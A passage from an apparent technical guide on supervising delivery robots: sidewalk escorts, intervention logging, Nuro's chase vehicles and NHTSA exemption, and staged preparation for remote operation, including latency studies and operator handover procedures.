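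The field studies described here give only indirect evidence of how large these effects are, because none ran the same robot on the same street with and without a visible escort.

Cheon and Shin spent a week in each of two Seoul districts, walking near the robots throughout their working day for a total of more than 120 hours. They interviewed field operators, staff and owners at 15 businesses, and more than 30 people who regularly shared the street with the robots. In the central district, which has about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, two to five robots ran at a time while a company employee monitored them from a distance. Pedestrians hurrying along while looking at their phones often nearly collided with the robots. In both districts, people nearly always gave way, often after the robot sounded a horn or announced that it was delivering. People also touched the robots and fiddled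 with their antennas. In the quieter district, some opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants.

People behaved as if the robot were alone even when an escort in plain clothes followed at a distance, so planners should expect near-collisions and opened lids once there is no escort within arm's length. People who worked on the street were more likely to notice the escort. One facility manager said that when he saw "a young guy following along", he assumed it was a test day. The people who meet a robot most often, such as couriers, cleaners and shop staff, may therefore be the first to change their behaviour around even a discreet escort.

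The two researchers also went along as companions. A delivery rider mistook them for missionaries, who often work in pairs in South Korea. The researchers switched from notebooks to phones to take notes because a notebook made them look like investigators.

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, had the same difficulty in Britain, where their presence may have affected the behaviour they filmed. They recorded about 12 hours of video over three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton, following Starship's delivery robots on ordinary trips, including some they had ordered themselves. One of them also spent a week making field observations in Tallinn. A window cleaner who stood aside for a robot said "come on, then", possibly for the benefit of the researcher filming him. They chose clips in which their presence seemed to matter less, which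 was sensible but does not replace a comparison with robots that nobody was following.

A company can test whether a visible escort makes drivers more likely to yield to its robot. It alternates days when the escort wears a vest and walks beside the robot with days when the escort wears ordinary clothes and follows some way back. It keeps the route and hours the same and uses the robot's cameras to count how many drivers yield. If 80 percent yield with the visible escort and 60 percent yield without one, about 80 crossings of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference. At ten crossings a day, that takes a little over three weeks of weekdays. The company should start only after the robot has shown that it waits properly at the curb, because following at a distance exposes the robot to drivers who don't stop.

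When an escort wears plain clothes, people blocked by the robot cannot tell whom to ask for help. An escort who follows at a distance without a uniform should carry identification and come forward as soon as anyone has a problem with the robot.

### Help that nobody pays for

Robots without a visible escort often get help from strangers. For *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024) searched TikTok in November 2022 and narrowed 612 clips to 117. In 14 cases a robot could not continue on its own, and a passer-by helped in 13 of them. Seven people pushed the robot, and six pressed a crossing button for it or cleared something out of its way.

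A company cannot plan on strangers helping in 13 out of 14 cases. The search terms included "lost" and "why", which favour robots in trouble, and a rescue makes a better clip than a robot sitting alone for an hour. At least 11 of the 13 helpers were filming or knew that someone was filming them. The videos are better evidence of what robots need help with. An escort does these jobs without thinking, but after the escort leaves, the robot has to wait unless a stranger does them. One Seoul shopkeeper said that when a parked bicycle blocks the way, the robot sometimes "just waits until someone moves it".

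Yu and colleagues saw pedestrians try to guide a waiting robot across the road, which slowed their own crossing and may have put them in danger. At one junction without signals, three out of five drivers stopped completely for a robot that showed no sign of crossing, and elsewhere drivers reversed because they thought they were in its way. An escort at the curb can wave such drivers on. Without one, the robot and the drivers may each wait for the other.

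The British videos show smaller favours that people barely notice doing. A restaurant worker pulled in his trolley and held back a traffic cone for about ten seconds so that a robot could pass. Two people walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Pelikan and colleagues call this accommodation work, and point out that accommodating a robot does not mean accepting it. Some people also have to do more of this work than others. In one of the TikTok clips, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way round the robot, while a man stepped out onto the driveway.

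Researchers disagree less about whether passers-by help robots than about how to describe that help. People in Tallinn freed robots stuck in snow, and researchers there saw mostly friendly reactions. But Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-design Accessible Public Robots*, note the Tallinn study's ethical objection that passers-by are giving delivery companies free labour. The same act can be both friendly and free labour. This help complicates a company's decision about whether to withdraw its escorts, because a delivery counts as a success even when a stranger helped, and the company's figures attribute the stranger's work to the robot.

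### What to write down

The Hamburg robot automatically logged the time and place of every manual takeover and every return to automated driving. The escort has to record why they acted and who had to step into the gutter, because the robot cannot.

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Conditions of the trip | Route, start and end time, number of crossings, weather, crowding; the escort's distance and whether the escort was recognisable as staff |
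| Each intervention | Time, place, which control, what the escort saw, and what the escort thought would happen otherwise |
| Each halt that ended without staff help | Duration, apparent cause, and the width left for people to pass |
| Routine help from the escort | Crossing buttons pressed, objects moved, cars waved through or held back |
| Help from the public | What they did and whether they entered the roadway |
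| Burden on the public | People who stopped, left the sidewalk or nearly tripped, and anyone with a wheelchair, cane or pushchair |
| Interference | Touching, blocking, opened lids |
| Stop checks | Each control tested, from what distance, and the result |

Routine help is the kind of intervention escorts are most likely to leave out of their logs. An escort who presses the same crossing button twelve times a day soon stops thinking of it as an intervention, even though it may be the one thing the robot can never do alone.

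Escorts should log halts but also give the robot time to get moving again on its own. In the British videos, wheelie bins held a robot up for 30 to more than 60 seconds at a time, and scaffolding held one up for a minute. An escort who moves a bin after ten seconds records a failure that the robot might have resolved. The company can set a waiting time, say 90 seconds, for halts on a wide sidewalk when nobody needs to get past. It should never apply in a crossing or where the robot leaves too little room for a wheelchair.

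Writing takes the escort's eyes off the street, so logging has to be quick. The escort can press a button on the controller to mark each stop, then dictate the details once the robot has parked. At the end of the shift, the escort and the operator should replay each marked stop with the sensor data and put it in one of three groups: the robot had already begun to brake, the robot had not reacted and should have, or the recording is inconclusive. The third group will be large at first, mainly because escorts will have stepped in early, and the company should not count those stops as successes for the robot.

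## Following a road-going robot in a chase vehicle

Nuro, a Californian company founded in 2016, used chase vehicles to supervise a small driverless vehicle that carried groceries in Arizona. It had previously put safety drivers inside ordinary cars, and it has since moved to supervising driverless vehicles remotely.

### From converted cars to the R1

Nuro first fitted its sensors and software to ordinary passenger cars, with a safety driver at the wheel. In October 2018 it told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it had run such cars on public roads continuously for the past year. The prototype of its newest delivery robot still drove only on a private site laid out like a neighbourhood.

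NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption for an Electric Vehicle* (2019) summarises Nuro's reasons for wanting more road testing. The company said it had "nearly exhausted the safety gains" from its existing programmes, and that a converted car could not show how people react to a vehicle as unusual as its robot. The second point is a good one, since a converted Prius with someone at the wheel looks like an ordinary car. But Nuro gave the regulator no mileage or description of the driving conditions, so nobody outside the company could check whether the gains had nearly run out.

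In Scottsdale, Arizona, Nuro first delivered groceries for the supermarket chain Kroger in converted Priuses with backup drivers. Within a few months, in December 2018, it added the R1, a four-wheeled vehicle with no space for a person, according to Phoenix New Times' *Nuro Tells Police How to Stop Unmanned Vehicles in Arizona* (2018). Kroger said the R1 would stay on streets with a 25 mph limit around one store and off McDowell Road, the busy road outside it. The R1 could drive itself only on streets that Nuro's crewed cars had already mapped.

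Nuro then followed the same sequence in Houston. Digital Trends' *Nuro's awesome robot delivery pods are tootling into Texas* (2019) reported that the company again started with Priuses, this time in four ZIP codes, and planned to bring in the R1 later that year. The software had already been used for thousands of deliveries in Scottsdale, but the Houston streets were new, so it made sense to put a driver back in the car. Accounts of the R1's use in Houston differ. KQED's *A Self-Driving Delivery Vehicle Gets Green Light From Federal Highway Safety Agency* (2020) reported that it had delivered groceries there, while The Robot Report mentioned only the converted Priuses that same month.

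### The crew's work

Nuro told Arizona police that a "safety chase" vehicle would usually follow the R1. The chase vehicle would look like an ordinary car but carry equipment to monitor the robot and take control of it as a backup. Nuro had also promised, in a safety report that September, that remote operators would monitor its robots "at all times", so the R1 had two sets of supervisors. A sensible rule is to let either set stop the robot at any moment, but let only its operator restart it.

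The chase vehicle needs two people, one who only drives and one who watches the robot with a hand on the stop control. In the simulator experiments described earlier, people missed faults when they had a second task, and driving is that kind of task. The crew should test the stop control daily with both vehicles moving and the chase vehicle at its full following distance, because a test in the depot is a poor check of the radio link on the street.

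The observer needs two separate commands. *Pull over* makes the robot find a place at the curb and park, and the observer should use it for anything that can wait a few seconds, such as a flapping cargo door or a route that leads into roadworks. *Emergency stop* brakes the robot in its lane. It is a last resort, as it is for a sidewalk robot in a crossing, because it leaves a vehicle weighing over a tonne standing in traffic.

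If the robot stalls, the chase vehicle stops behind it with hazard lights on to shield it from traffic. The observer asks the remote operator whether the robot is waiting for something, since Nuro warned police that a stationary R1 may simply have detected an obstacle. If the robot can still move, the operator or the observer drives it to the curb. If not, the crew tows it. Nuro's chase vehicles carried tow hooks for this, an advantage over a control room, which would have to send a truck.

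### When police want to stop the robot

Arizona's governor required companies with fully driverless vehicles to tell police how to deal with them. Scottsdale's police received Nuro's eight-page guide on 1 November 2018, some weeks before the R1 started deliveries.

In the guide, Nuro advised officers who wanted the robot off the road to pull over the chase vehicle as they would any other car. The crew would then bring the robot to the roadside "in convoy" and hand over the documents. The stop is almost an ordinary one, since the officer has a person to question.

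The plan depends on the officer recognising the chase vehicle, which Nuro had made to look ordinary. An officer who notices only the robot may try to signal to it, or stop an unrelated driver who has pulled in behind it. A sign on the back of the chase vehicle reading "following a driverless vehicle" would solve most of this at almost no cost. But the sign might also change how other drivers behave around the convoy, which matters if the company is using the trips to study them.

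Without a chase vehicle, the officer could call a hotline, and Nuro's staff would disable the robot remotely and get it off the roadway. That takes longer, and at 25 mph a robot travels about 670 metres in the minute an officer might need to find the number and explain which vehicle is at fault. Nuro agreed not to let the robot drive itself again after any police stop until staff had completed a checklist that included spoken confirmation from the officers.

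Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for Texas, gives the same job to the software in Lucid Gravity cars, which can run with nobody aboard. When a car detects emergency lights and sirens, it stops, disables its motors, locks its brakes and turns on its hazard lights. Officers can then call the hotline, and the car waits for their spoken permission before it resumes. This works without a crew, as long as the car detects the siren. A company that plans to withdraw its chase vehicle could ask the local police to try a few stops while the crew is still there to step in.

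### What the crew can prevent

The R1's successor, the R2, had the same top speed of 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second. If a crew member takes 1.5 seconds to notice a danger and press the button, the robot travels about 17 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 12.5 metres. The crew therefore needs to see trouble about 29 metres ahead of the robot, or 2.6 seconds away at top speed, and any delay in the radio link increases that distance.

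The crew of a chase vehicle has a poor view of the road directly ahead of the robot. With a two-second gap, the vehicle is 22 metres behind. The R2 robot was 43 inches wide and 73 high (1.09 by 1.85 metres), so someone sitting in an ordinary car cannot see over it. If the crew's eyes are 2 metres behind their own front bumper, the robot hides a strip of road about 1.7 metres wide at a point 10 metres ahead of it, and 2.6 metres wide at 30 metres. The crew can see someone step off the curb, but not a person standing directly in the robot's path.

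The table compares a crew that sees the danger at once, which is a generous assumption, with a robot that needs 0.3 seconds to detect it and brake. The 0.3 seconds is also an assumption, not a measurement of any Nuro vehicle.

| Person appears this far ahead | Crew presses stop | Robot brakes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Hit at 40 km/h | Hit at 28 km/h |
| 15 m | Hit at 40 km/h | Hit at 10 km/h |
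| 20 m | Hit at 35 km/h | Robot stops |
| 25 m | Hit at 23 km/h | Robot stops |
| 30 m | Robot stops | Robot stops |

Within about 17 metres the crew makes no difference, and the outcome depends on the robot's own braking and on how badly it hurts someone it hits. To reduce injuries, Nuro gave the R2 a front end that absorbs energy, which a chase vehicle cannot provide. Nuro's *2021 ESG Report* (2022) cites studies with the University of Virginia in which this design could cut pedestrian injury risk by 20 percent or more in some crashes, though the figure is Nuro's own.

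| Hazard | What the chase crew can do |
|---|---|
| Someone steps out close in front | Nothing in time |
| A driver runs a red light across the robot's path | Usually nothing in time |
| The robot drifts slowly out of its lane | Stop it, if they notice early |
| The robot heads for a closed road, a flood or a fire scene | Make it pull over |
| The robot stalls in a traffic lane | Shield it, then drive or tow it away |
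| A driver behind does not see the stalled robot | Take the impact or prevent it |
| The robot's cellular link fails | Stop it, if the crew has a separate radio link |
| A crash has already happened | Help the injured and talk to police |

Most of what the crew can do falls in the lower half of the table, after the robot has stopped or slowly gone wrong. A company that records its interventions by row will learn which of the crew's tasks it must replace when it stops using the chase vehicle. For example, a control room cannot tow a robot, so a company whose crew towed one six times in a month would need another way to do it.

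### Hazards the second car adds

*Other cars cut in.* On a city street, a gap of 22 metres is big enough to tempt other drivers. If one moves in and follows the robot at one second, the crew has to drop back behind that car and ends up about 38 metres from the robot. The crew may lose sight of the robot, although the stop button should still work. They should then tell the remote operator, who slows the robot or has it pull over until the crew is back in position. Following more closely discourages cutting in, but it makes the next two problems worse.

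If the robot brakes hard, a chase vehicle following two seconds behind, with the same 1.5-second reaction time, stops with 5 to 6 metres to spare. With a one-second gap, it hits the robot at about 27 km/h and may push it into the person the robot stopped for. Automated vehicles can brake for things a human driver would ignore, so the chase driver and the driver behind the chase vehicle both have to expect stops with no visible reason.

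*Traffic lights split the convoy.* The chase vehicle reaches the stop line a little over two seconds after the robot, so if the robot crosses one second into a three-second yellow light, the chase vehicle arrives on red and must stop. In thirty seconds the robot could be more than 300 metres away, so the company should program it to pull over beyond the junction, or have the remote operator order it to. The robot could also stop at yellow lights more readily while it has a convoy, but this changes the driving that the company is trying to test.

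A chase vehicle also adds traffic to the street. Every delivery now involves a car with two people in it, and that car can hit a cyclist. The company should count the chase vehicle's crashes and near misses as part of the trial, because the car may be more dangerous than the robot if the robot is driving well.

### The 2020 exemption for the R2

In February 2020 NHTSA granted Nuro a two-year exemption for the R2, which the agency's documents call the R2X. It was the first exemption NHTSA had granted under its general exemption power for a vehicle with an automated driving system. The exemption did not give Nuro permission to drive the R2 without a human, though it is easy to mistake for that.

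NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) exempted the R2 from requirements to have mirrors, have a windshield of approved glazing, and switch off the rear camera image soon after the vehicle leaves reverse. These requirements are meant to benefit people inside a vehicle, and the R2 carried no one. Mirrors could also hurt pedestrians because they stick out.

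Nuro didn't need an exemption to leave out the driver. The R2 counted as a low-speed vehicle, a class that NHTSA created in 1998 for vehicles like golf carts. The class covers vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 mph and a rated weight under 3,000 pounds. They have to meet only one federal standard, which doesn't require a steering wheel or pedals. The R1 had been running in Scottsdale under the same standard and had mirrors and a windshield, although nobody used them.

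NHTSA compared the R2 with an imaginary R2 that had the mirrors, windshield and camera setting covered by the waivers. Both would have the same driving software, so the agency did not have to decide how well the software drove. Several commenters, including the Center for Auto Safety, objected to this gap or wanted more information about the software's ability, the operating domain and the remote operators. NHTSA answered that the law did not make driving ability relevant to these three waivers, and it addressed the concern by attaching conditions to the exemption. Its reading of the statute seems fair, but it means the exemption is not a finding that the R2 was safe without a chase vehicle, since the agency never examined that.

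Nuro and NHTSA also described the remote operator's role differently. In its petition, Nuro said that remote operators would serve as a backup, similar to safety drivers in other companies' tests, and would connect over several independent cellular links. NHTSA called remote operation a "fallback" rather than the main way of controlling the vehicle. NHTSA's description is more careful, because a safety driver sees the road directly and has a brake pedal, while a remote operator can neither see the road nor brake if the connection drops.

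The agency allowed at most 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months, or 5,000 in total, and attached reporting terms for the vehicles' whole working life:

| When | What Nuro had to report or do |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of a crash | Tell NHTSA, if the robot was moving or another vehicle hit it |
| Within 7 days after that | Crash data, and a timeline of the 30 seconds before the crash or before a remote operator took over, including signal delay |
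| Every 90 days | Miles under software control and under remote control, takeovers, safe stops, traffic violations, contacts with police, hard braking |
| At any time | Be able to order every robot to stop safely |
| After a cyberattack that could affect safety | Stop the whole fleet, and restart only with NHTSA's approval |

Nuro had asked for narrower reporting, and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers wanted it to end with the two years. NHTSA refused both.

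A company can use much of this list for its own records, with two changes. First, it should set a lower acceleration threshold if it wants to learn from hard stops. NHTSA asked about accelerations of at least 0.7 g sustained for 0.15 seconds, but a stop at 5 metres per second squared is only about 0.5 g. Second, it should log miles with and without a chase vehicle separately, and record the crew's interventions in the same way as the remote operator's. The terms don't mention chase vehicles, so a report could show 10,000 miles without a remote takeover and leave out that a crew had followed the whole way, ready to intervene.

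### How the chase vehicle left

Nuro does not appear to have published when it stopped using chase vehicles, where it first did so, or what evidence it based the decision on. Its 2018 guide for police already covered robots operating without chase vehicles, so it had planned the change from the beginning. Phoenix New Times asked when the crews might be withdrawn, and Nuro did not return its messages.

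The closest thing to a public justification is in Fortune (2020), which presented the R2's low speed and small size as compensation for having no safety driver aboard. Both make a crash less severe, but they don't help when the robot stalls in a lane or a police officer wants to talk to someone. The chase crew was most useful in those situations.

A vehicle announced as "driverless" may still have a crew following it. The R1 had no safety driver in 2018, but a crew was usually a few seconds behind it. *Nuro's self-driving robot will deliver Domino's pizza orders to customers in Houston* reported that the R2 began delivering pizzas there in April 2021. In November 2024 Nuro announced a larger area for vehicles with nobody inside, in Houston and in Mountain View and Palo Alto, California. Its operating chief told EVMagz that they would run at night for the first time and on all roads except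 freeways, with "no safety driver present". The vehicles could now reach 35 mph, which increased the distance a crew would need to stop one from 29 metres to 48. A reader of such a statement still needs to know who could reach the vehicle, and how soon.

The 2026 plan for Texas allows a Gravity with a safety operator aboard to use highways at up to 70 mph. Without an operator, the car may drive at up to 45 mph, only on surface streets with speed limits of 45 mph or lower, and a remote assistant monitors it. After a crash, a Nuro employee comes to the scene and the company tows the car. The plan gives no arrival time for the employee, whereas a chase crew would arrive within seconds.

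These are passenger cars, and Nuro has largely moved away from delivery robots. The company kept its R1s on display at its headquarters. The Robot Report wrote that in 2022 Nuro laid off staff in Arizona and Houston and closed its Phoenix depot, and a source familiar with its operations described it as far behind schedule in Houston. A year later it paused a plan to build thousands of its third model, the R3, with the Chinese carmaker BYD, according to BusinessGhana's *Nuro is gearing up for a comeback* (2024). Headlines from September 2024 and April 2025 on Nuro's website describe a move from delivery robots to licensing its software. The Texas plan mentions the "custom Nuro Robot" among the vehicles the company has used, but its instructions for police cover only the Prius and the Gravity.

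## Preparing remote operation while the escort is still present

Nuro's R1 had both remote operators and a chase crew who could catch a mistake. A company with sidewalk robots can get the same overlap by connecting a remote operator before it moves the escort back. Remote systems can fail in their own ways, such as when the video freezes, a camera misses a toddler next to the front wheel, or a brake command arrives a second late. With an escort beside the robot, such a failure usually results in only a stop and a log entry.

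The escort also knows what was on the street. An operator who overlooks a cyclist on the screen won't record the cyclist, so the company can learn of the miss only by comparing the operator's notes with the escort's.

The escort's stop control must not depend on the network that carries the operator's video, or one fault could disable both. The operator has to work as if nobody were on the street. If the escort warns of an approaching car over the headset, the trial tests the escort's ability to spot traffic rather than the operator's.

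### Watch, assist, drive, then break things

The safest order gives the distant person a little more power over the robot at each stage.

In the first stage, *watching*, the escort stays in charge and the remote operator has video and sound but no controls. At each crossing, the operator records "go" or "wait" before the robot leaves the curb. On a route with one crossing, 50 round trips give 100 of these decisions to compare with the escort's. A "go" when the escort waited is the serious error, and the video usually shows why it happened.

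In the *assisting* stage, the remote person becomes the operator and answers the robot's requests. The software still steers and brakes, so a late or mistaken answer rarely hurts anyone by itself. *Driving* follows, first on a wide, empty sidewalk, then around obstacles, and finally at crossings. A company such as Coco, whose robots at first had no software for an operator to assist, has to go straight from watching to driving, which makes the escort more important.

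*Staged emergencies* come last because they remove things the operator relies on. The company cuts the data link, covers a camera, has a colleague bump the robot from behind, or switches off a motor.

In Japan, putting a remote person in charge also moves the robot to category 4 if the software drives it, or category 5 if a person does. Before such a trial, the Kagoshima police check the robot on the road, in principle along the whole route and in light and traffic like those expected in the trial. They look for faults, accidents and breaches of the law, and confirm that the operator can step in and stop the robot. Only people named in the application may operate it, so the company should train its relief staff before it applies.

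### What the operator needs

The Kagoshima criteria, described earlier, set out what a remote operator must be able to do. They contain almost no numbers, so a company has to turn them into tests. Most of these tests are easy to run while an escort is present.

| Requirement | A test with the escort on the street |
|---|---|
| See and hear about as well as a pedestrian | The escort circles the robot at 1, 3 and 5 metres, standing and then crouching to a child's height, and the operator reports every moment the escort disappears |
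| Talk with people near the robot | Beside a busy road, the escort and the operator repeat sentences back to each other |
| Learn of a crash at once | A colleague nudges the robot with a padded pole from outside the cameras' view, and the company times the operator's response |
| Get a warning before help becomes necessary, if the operator may look away | The company measures the time between the alert and the point where the robot would have needed a person |
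| Automatic stop when delay passes a set limit | An engineer adds delay to the connection, and the escort notes where the robot stops |

Sound is easy to overlook when preparing for remote operation. Coco's early robot, the Coco 1, had several cameras, but its operators also used a microphone to listen for sirens before crossing a road, New Atlas reported. An operator can often hear an ambulance well before any camera on a knee-high robot can show it.

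The Kagoshima police let a company rely on video and sound alone to notice a crash. That works when the robot hits something in front of it, but not well for a light contact at the rear, such as a wheel running over someone's foot. A contact sensor on the bumper is a cheap improvement.

Training has to cover the operator's legal responsibility, emergencies, and the effects of delay and a limited view. The escort can help with the limited view by walking the route with each new operator and pointing out what the screen doesn't show, such as a driveway hidden behind a hedge at a crossing.

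### Where the delay comes from

A remote operator sees the street with a delay, because the robot's camera has to capture the scene, a computer on the robot has to compress the image, the network has to carry it, and another computer has to decode it for the screen. There is a second delay while the operator's steering command travels back and the motors respond. Engineers call the first delay, from the camera lens to the screen, *glass-to-glass*, and the second, from the operator's wheel to the vehicle's, *motion-to-motion*.

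Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both halves on a remotely driven car in Luxembourg. They put motion sensors on both steering wheels, a light in front of the car's camera and a light detector on the operator's screen, and synchronised the clocks by satellite. Over a commercial 5G network the delays averaged 499 milliseconds in total:

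| Part | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms |
| Preparing and compressing the image | 39 ms |
| Network, car to operator | 15 ms |
| Decoding the image | 10 ms |
| Waiting for the screen to refresh | 8 ms |
| Reading the operator's steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Processing the command at both ends | 20 ms |
| Network, operator to car | 10 ms |
| Car's steering responds | 270 ms |

The network accounts for 25 of the 499 milliseconds. The median delay was 498 milliseconds on 5G and 516 on 4G, so switching networks would have made little difference. The camera and steering account for nearly 400 milliseconds, but the team estimated both by subtracting the other parts from the total, so these estimates include any errors in the other parts. The car also stood still in a parking lot throughout the test. A moving robot passes between phone masts and behind buildings, and its longest delays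 matter more than its average delay. A small robot with electric wheel motors may also respond much faster than a car's steering, so every company should measure its own machine.

Camera-to-screen delays in other studies are fairly similar. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, recorded an average of 202 milliseconds. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reported 150 to 160 milliseconds for most readings, and its 5G network would add about 20 milliseconds.

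| Delay | Where it comes from | Distance at 4 km/h | Distance at 6 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | Fast camera and screen | 17 cm | 25 cm |
| 200 ms | Camera to screen in Luxembourg | 22 cm | 33 cm |
| 500 ms | Whole loop in Luxembourg | 56 cm | 83 cm |
| 1 second | Assumed bad moment on the network | 1.1 m | 1.7 m |

These distances add to the distance the robot travels while the operator reacts. With the 1.5-second reaction time and the braking assumed earlier for an escort, an operator with a half-second delay stops the robot in 3.7 metres at 6 km/h, compared with 2.9 metres for the escort. At 4 km/h the operator needs only 2.4 metres, so slowing down more than makes up for the delay. *住宅街における配送ロボットサービスの取組み状況* (Panasonic Holdings, 2022) describes a robot with a maximum speed of 6 km/h that ran at 4 km/h in service.

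### What people can still do with a delay

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot with a joystick under delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The researchers suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, because beyond it participants did not slow down further and the brain signals linked to mental workload levelled off. These results measure strain rather than safety, and with ten participants the experiment could easily have missed a small further change.

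Shorter delays seem to do little harm. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, had 29 students drive a simulated city route with pedestrians, traffic lights and overtaking. Driving was not significantly worse at 150 milliseconds than at 50, although steering and braking were slightly sharper. A *predictive display*, which draws the vehicle at its estimated current position, did not help. Earlier studies that they review found a benefit, mostly at 500 to 700 milliseconds. In one, a delay of 500 milliseconds cut speed by 30 percent, and the display restored most of the lost speed. A company with a total delay of half a second therefore has more reason to try such a display than one with a delay of 150 milliseconds.

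Provost and colleagues also quote a rule that performance starts to suffer at 100 milliseconds of latency and becomes unacceptable after 500. The rule comes from a study of multiplayer computer games, so it is weak support for a safety limit.

With a half-second loop delay, an operator can still back a robot out of a doorway or steer it round a scooter. At 1 km/h the robot moves 14 centimetres during the delay, which is tolerable if there are 20 centimetres of clearance on each side. The operator can also decide when to cross, provided they allow for cars being closer than they appear on screen. A car at 30 km/h has moved 1.7 metres since the camera captured the image. The robot still has to brake by itself to avoid sudden collisions, as it does with an escort.

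The limits are tighter for road-going robots. Testouri and colleagues judged remote driving safe below 20 km/h with the delay they measured. Companies go further, and Musicant and colleagues note that the German start-up Vay has begun remote driving in Las Vegas. This shows that Vay thinks remote driving is workable, but a crash record would be stronger evidence.

### Driving the robot, drawing its path or approving one

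An operator can avoid much of the delay by giving the robot instructions that take several seconds to carry out. In *waypoint guidance*, the operator clicks points on a map or camera image, and the robot joins them into a path and follows it. According to *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), the vehicle makes the final decision and may depart from the points to avoid an obstacle, which can lead to slow stop-and-go driving. In *approval*, the software proposes one or more manoeuvres, and the operator picks one or refuses them all. In a related design, the operator chooses a command, such as "Bypass from Left" in *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), and the vehicle plans the path.

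| | Remote driving | Path or waypoints | Approving a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Steers and brakes continuously | Marks where the robot should go | Accepts, chooses or refuses |
| Robot's software | Need not drive at all | Follows the path and brakes for obstacles | Also finds the path |
| Effect of a half-second delay | Every correction arrives late | Small once the robot has the path | Small, if approvals expire quickly |
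| If the link drops | No driver | Can follow the path to a safe stop | Can finish the approved manoeuvre |
| Suits | Failed software, very odd places | Obstacles the software cannot solve | Crossings and simple detours |

Researchers disagree about where driving ends and assistance begins. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, count drawing a path as assistance, although the 2022 survey put a version of it under remote driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) bases the distinction on how the vehicle's software processes what the control centre sends. In practice, a planner can ask whether the robot can reject the instruction. If it will follow a drawn line into a wall, the operator is in effect driving. The label can also have legal consequences. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation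 Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, described remote driving as still prohibited in Germany, where the law allowed other remote support.

Colley and colleagues used a simulation to compare three ways of remotely guiding automated cars through highway roadworks: drawing a path with the mouse, clicking waypoints, or choosing among up to three paths that the software offered. The 23 participants had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote control. Each used every method with one to four cars needing help at once, and had 120 seconds to clear all the requests. The researchers counted missed requests, measured how far the cars strayed from the lane centre, and gave questionnaires on workload and usability.

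| Method | Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an offered path | 82 | 6.1 |
| Clicking waypoints | 65 | 8.0 |
| Drawing a path | 58 | 9.7 |

Drawing led to the most missed requests, and the gap grew sharply with four cars. Choosing a path kept the cars closest to the lane centre, and participants ranked it first. The paper's abstract reports lower satisfaction with choosing a path, but a lower score on that questionnaire meant a better rating, so the detailed results indicate higher satisfaction.

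The experiment favours choosing a path in one respect, since the software always had paths to offer, whereas a robot on a sidewalk often calls for help because its software has found no way through. The experiment also had no delay, and the cars avoided collisions by themselves.

Colley and colleagues did not test remote driving, but *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) did. Seven people with remote-control experience drove a one-tenth-scale vehicle round a 30-metre track. The median lap took 80 seconds with a steering wheel, 101 when they set the path first with a mouse and controlled the speed from a keyboard, and 111 with a touchscreen. Median workload was 53 out of 100 with the wheel and 34 with the mouse, and most participants preferred the mouse. The paper describes the workload difference as significant but gives a p-value of 0.2033,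 which is not significant, so there may be a misprint. There were no collisions with any method, so the study can't rank the methods on safety.

Setting the path first isn't always slower than driving the robot directly. *Trajectory Guidance* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2024) found on a prototype taxi that it could possibly outperform direct driving in some situations. Even when it is slower, an extra 20 seconds matters little for a delivery robot. It makes sense for operators to approve the software's proposal when it is sound, set waypoints when there is no sound proposal, and drive remotely only when neither method works. While the escort is there, the company can test this on its own route by having operators pass the same badly parked scooter 20 times with each method.

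### Being called in suddenly

An operator who connects only when the alarm sounds lacks the context that ten minutes of watching would have provided. For example, the operator may see a stopped robot and an empty sidewalk ahead without knowing that a group of schoolchildren is coming up behind it. Video also gives less detail than eyesight, the operator cannot feel the robot tilt or slip, and someone who has just been helping another robot may still be thinking about that robot's street.

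*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reviews several studies of drivers inside partly automated cars, which give some idea of how long people need to take over. In one, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. In another, they were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds. These people were already sitting in the car, so a distant operator probably needs at least as long. A sidewalk robot at 6 km/h covers 27 to 50 metres in 16 to 30 seconds, and few robots can foresee trouble that far ahead.

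A delivery robot has a great advantage over a car on a highway because it can stop before calling an operator. This doesn't work on a crossing, where the lights may change before the operator understands the scene. The operator should therefore connect while the robot is still at the curb and stay connected until it reaches the other side.

A workable handover has these steps:

1. The robot stops and sends the reason for the request, with the last ten seconds of video.
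2. The operator looks through every camera, listens, and says aloud what is around the robot.
3. The operator takes control, and the escort confirms it by headset.
4. The operator makes one short, slow movement to get a feel for the delay.
5. After handing control back, the operator keeps watching until the software has driven several metres.

The escort should say nothing about the scene until the operator has finished the second step. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) showed ten people videos of driving scenes, stopped each one, and asked what was happening and what could happen next. In a drill, a trainer can freeze the operator's screen ten seconds after connection, ask the same questions, and compare the answers with what the escort sees.

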